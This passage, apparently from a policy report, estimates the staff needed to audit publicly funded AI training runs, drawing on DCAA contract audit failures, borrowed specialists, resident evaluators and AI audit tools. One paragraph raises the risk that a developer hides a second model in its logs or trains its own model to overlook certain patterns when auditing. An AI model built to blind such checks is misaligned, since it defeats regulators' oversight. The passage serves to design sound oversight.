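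Private audits cost about $45,000 on average, and DCAA-led audits about $385,000. GAO warns against comparing these figures because the firms received simpler audits and DCAA's costs include other work, such as checking whether claims are complete. The private audits recovered 35 cents for every dollar they cost, while DCAA's recovered $2.38. Simple, low-risk claims should contain fewer errors, so the lower recovery rate doesn't show that the private auditors were worse.

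The firms had trouble getting information. Some contractors were reluctant to give them data, and all five firms whose work GAO sampled asked for more time at least once. An AI developer would probably be at least as reluctant to show its training methods to a private company, especially one that also works for its competitors.

The quality of the work is a more serious concern. The DoD Inspector General's *Evaluation of Incurred Cost Audits Performed by Non-Federal Auditors* (2025) examined 16 of the private audits and found 34 violations of government auditing standards in 11 of them. In eight audits, the evidence did not fully support the conclusions. Four had inadequate samples. In all 11, the auditors documented their work poorly and failed to ask the contractor's managers required questions, such as whether any investigation or lawsuit could affect the audit.

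Several of the mistakes would be easy to repeat in an AI audit:

- One firm approved $1.4 million in equipment rentals on the basis of invoices and accounting entries. These showed that the contractor had rented the equipment, but not that it had used it for the two contracts it charged. An auditor who checked GPU rental invoices without the job logs would make the same mistake.
- In another case, the contractor claimed $5 million in computing costs, but the auditor drew a sample from only $1.9 million of them. The firm explained that this amount came from the three largest contracts, which did not explain why it had ignored the rest.
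- A third auditor tested 59 transactions under a plan that required a larger sample if any of them was wrong. Three were wrong, and the auditor stopped at 59 anyway.
- A fourth auditor judged $92 million of labor costs reasonable because someone had approved the timesheets. An approved timesheet doesn't show whether the pay was too high, just as a manager's approval of a GPU job doesn't show that the job was needed.

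The inspector general chose the 16 audits because they had examined large costs and questioned little, so the 69% failure rate probably overstates the problem in the program as a whole. DCAA rejected the recommendations, arguing that the inspector general had not proved a systemic problem and that more checks on low-risk audits would add costs and delays and discourage small firms. It admitted that some of the documentation could have been better but considered the evidence sufficient.

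DCAA's own checks were not designed to find these failures. Its staff graded the firms on a checklist of at least 91 requirements, such as whether a report was free of arithmetic and grammar mistakes, but none of the requirements covered whether the evidence supported the conclusions. In GAO's sample of 57 private audits, which included six of the inspector general's 16 audits, the lowest grade was 96%.

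A state that hires private auditors for AI awards therefore still needs people who can judge their work. Private auditors might not save money, since the most limited grade of audit that Brundage and colleagues propose would cost 7% to 14% of the invented award. The main advantages of private firms are that they can pay market salaries and start quickly. The agency would still need one experienced engineer to choose the firm, approve its sampling plan before the work begins, and repeat a few of its tests, but hiring one engineer is much easier than hiring a whole team.

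### Borrowed specialists and a shared team

US agencies can temporarily borrow employees from each other, universities and some other outside organizations. They can also pay each other for work. A funding agency could therefore buy a model evaluation from CAISI or borrow an engineer from a national laboratory, where staff already run supercomputers and read job logs. IFP regards these arrangements as stopgaps that would not be enough to run even a minimal version of CAISI. They suit a single audit better, because the agency needs the engineers for only 32 person-weeks.

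Specialists an agency borrows to inspect an AI developer may have conflicts of interest because the field is small. A professor who examines the developer's model may have former students working there or hope to receive an award from the program that funded the training. A researcher on loan from another company will return to one of the developer's competitors. The agency should ask borrowed specialists about these ties before giving them access, and have a permanent employee sign the report.

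Borrowing staff also depends on another organization having people to spare. The Energy Department's laboratories need their own AI specialists for the Genesis Mission. An executive order signed in June 2026 directs the government to expand hiring of cybersecurity specialists, but the Congressional Research Service notes that it relies on money Congress had already provided.

A shared national team would be a better long-term solution for a country with several funding programs. If ten agencies had one award each, each agency would need about 0.7 of a machine learning engineer per year, and none could hire a good one for a part-time job. A single team of seven could work on all ten awards, reuse its software for comparing weights, and remember which explanations for missing GPU-hours turned out to be true. The UK institute's experience suggests that engineers are also more willing to join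 capable colleagues than to be the only specialist in a ministry.

The team could be part of a testing body, such as CAISI, or of an audit office, such as GAO. A testing body would attract engineers more easily, but CAISI's recent history makes it a risky choice until it has a stable leader, a budget set for several years and protection from political instructions. An audit office is more independent and understands evidence, but its pay rules and slower pace may put engineers off. It may be best for the testing body to employ the engineers and for the audit office to plan the audits, sign the reports and publish the findings.

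### Evaluators inside companies

Auditors could also work inside the developers. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (November 2026), Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for legislation that would place evaluators inside frontier developers, alongside mandatory risk assessments and outside testing. The proposal resembles DCAA's resident offices. An evaluator who sees training runs as they happen does not have to reconstruct them from logs and can ask an engineer about a strange result the same day.

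Placing two full-time evaluators at each of the five largest US developers, at $350,000 a year per evaluator, would cost $3.5 million a year, which is cheap for a government. Two evaluators at the invented developer would cost 16% of the award every year and have little to do once training had ended. Resident evaluators make sense for companies that train large models continuously. Those companies currently receive little or no public support for training, so the government would need a law to place evaluators there, rather than a condition in an award.

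Even with such a law, much would depend on who chooses the evaluators and what they may report. A bill that Anthropic had been circulating in Congress would not require evaluators to have a license, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (October 2026). This would help new testing organizations enter a field that has too few. But if a developer selected and paid its own evaluator, it could prefer one that rarely found problems. Licensing and government hiring don't guarantee good work either, as the Pentagon's experience with accounting firms shows. A public body should choose the evaluators, assign them to a different developer every few years, and let them report directly to the government.

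### AI tools for auditors

AI could reduce the number of engineers an audit needs. In *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier* (November 2026), OpenAI estimated that its agents, working without help, completed 46% of research tasks that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23% in March. They succeeded at 79% of tasks that involved monitoring training runs, which is similar to auditing job logs.

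Suppose the developer's logs contain 20,000 jobs and an engineer needs three minutes to compare each one with its stated purpose. Reading them all would take 1,000 hours, or 25 weeks of full-time work, so an auditor without AI would read only a sample. An AI system could read every entry and flag, say, 1,000 as suspicious, which the engineer could check in 50 hours. The engineer should also check a random sample of the unflagged entries. If all 300 entries in such a sample matched their stated purpose, the auditor could be about 95% confident that less than 1% of the unflagged entries did not.

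A log written by someone who wants to hide a second model is harder to judge than an ordinary one, so success rates from a company's own research may not apply. The auditor also needs to choose its AI carefully, because the developer could have trained its own model to overlook certain patterns, and using a competitor's model might require sending confidential logs to that competitor's servers. A model with published weights, run on an isolated computer, is safer even if it is less capable.

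Auditors would also have to pay for these tools. OpenAI's median researcher used $2,400 of AI a day at list prices. The engineers and security specialists in the staffing estimate work for 40 person-weeks, or 200 days. At the same rate, their AI use would cost $480,000, more than the $427,000 for everyone's pay and overhead. IFP's budget for CAISI sets computing at 8% of staff and overhead costs. For this audit, that percentage would give the engineers and security specialists about $170 each a day, a small fraction of what OpenAI's median researcher used.

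The comparison exaggerates the gap somewhat, because OpenAI pays less than list prices for its own models, and an auditor does not have to invent anything. But an auditor who can afford to run a test only 20 times will miss things that a developer finds by running it 2,000 times. The cheapest solution is to include AI use and GPU-hours for the auditors in the award. An extra 1% of the hypothetical award's computing time would be about 22,000 GPU-hours, worth $44,000. The developer should not be able to see what the auditors run with that time.

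### How far present capacity goes

Optimists can point out that few people are needed. The seven engineers and two security specialists required for ten audits are less than a tenth of the UK institute's technical staff. That institute did not exist before November 2023 and has since found serious safety gaps in every leading model it tested. Korea's ministry had ten experts read five teams' training logs within weeks. AI tools are also improving quickly, so an audit next year may need fewer engineers than one this year.

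Skeptics have some good reasons to doubt that public agencies can keep up with developers. The UK government was willing to spend hundreds of millions of pounds and hire people directly from leading companies, which few other governments have done. The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) has a fraction of that money, despite being in a much richer country, and no permanent director. Developers' researchers have the same improving AI tools as auditors and far more computing power to run them. An agency that hires capable engineers could still lose them after a year or forbid them to publish their findings.

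Public agencies have the staff and skill to audit most publicly funded training runs, because these are modest in size and an agency can limit the audit to the funded model. They probably lack the capacity to audit frontier developers. Auditing a company with a million chips and hundreds of experiments under way would take much more than 70 person-weeks, and no public body has shown that it can carry out such an audit.

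Public agencies are currently best equipped to audit the training record. The US Defense Contract Audit Agency, or any competent audit office, could compare GPU-hours, invoices and logs now with an engineer's help. Tracing the weights and checking the data would take a few borrowed specialists, and the events in South Korea show that a state can find them. A country that funds dozens of models would need a permanent team.

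Checking deployments requires fewer specialists, and the staff to do it already exist. Ordinary auditors can check most of the developer's deployment register, and an engineer can check the model versions in a few weeks.

To check downstream uses, agencies need lawyers who can write reporting duties into licenses. A few people could then follow up on the reports. More auditors would hardly help, because the developer has little of the evidence.

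The staff shortage is greatest for inspecting safety practices, because only specialist engineers can judge whether a developer's tests were any good. Among the bodies compared here, only the UK institute clearly has enough of these engineers to inspect repeatedly, and it would still need a right of access to the developer's training and decision records. CAISI could probably examine one or two funded models a year if it set other work aside. A funding agency elsewhere should secure its testers before it signs an award with safety conditions, because otherwise it may have nobody who can carry out the inspections it is entitled to.
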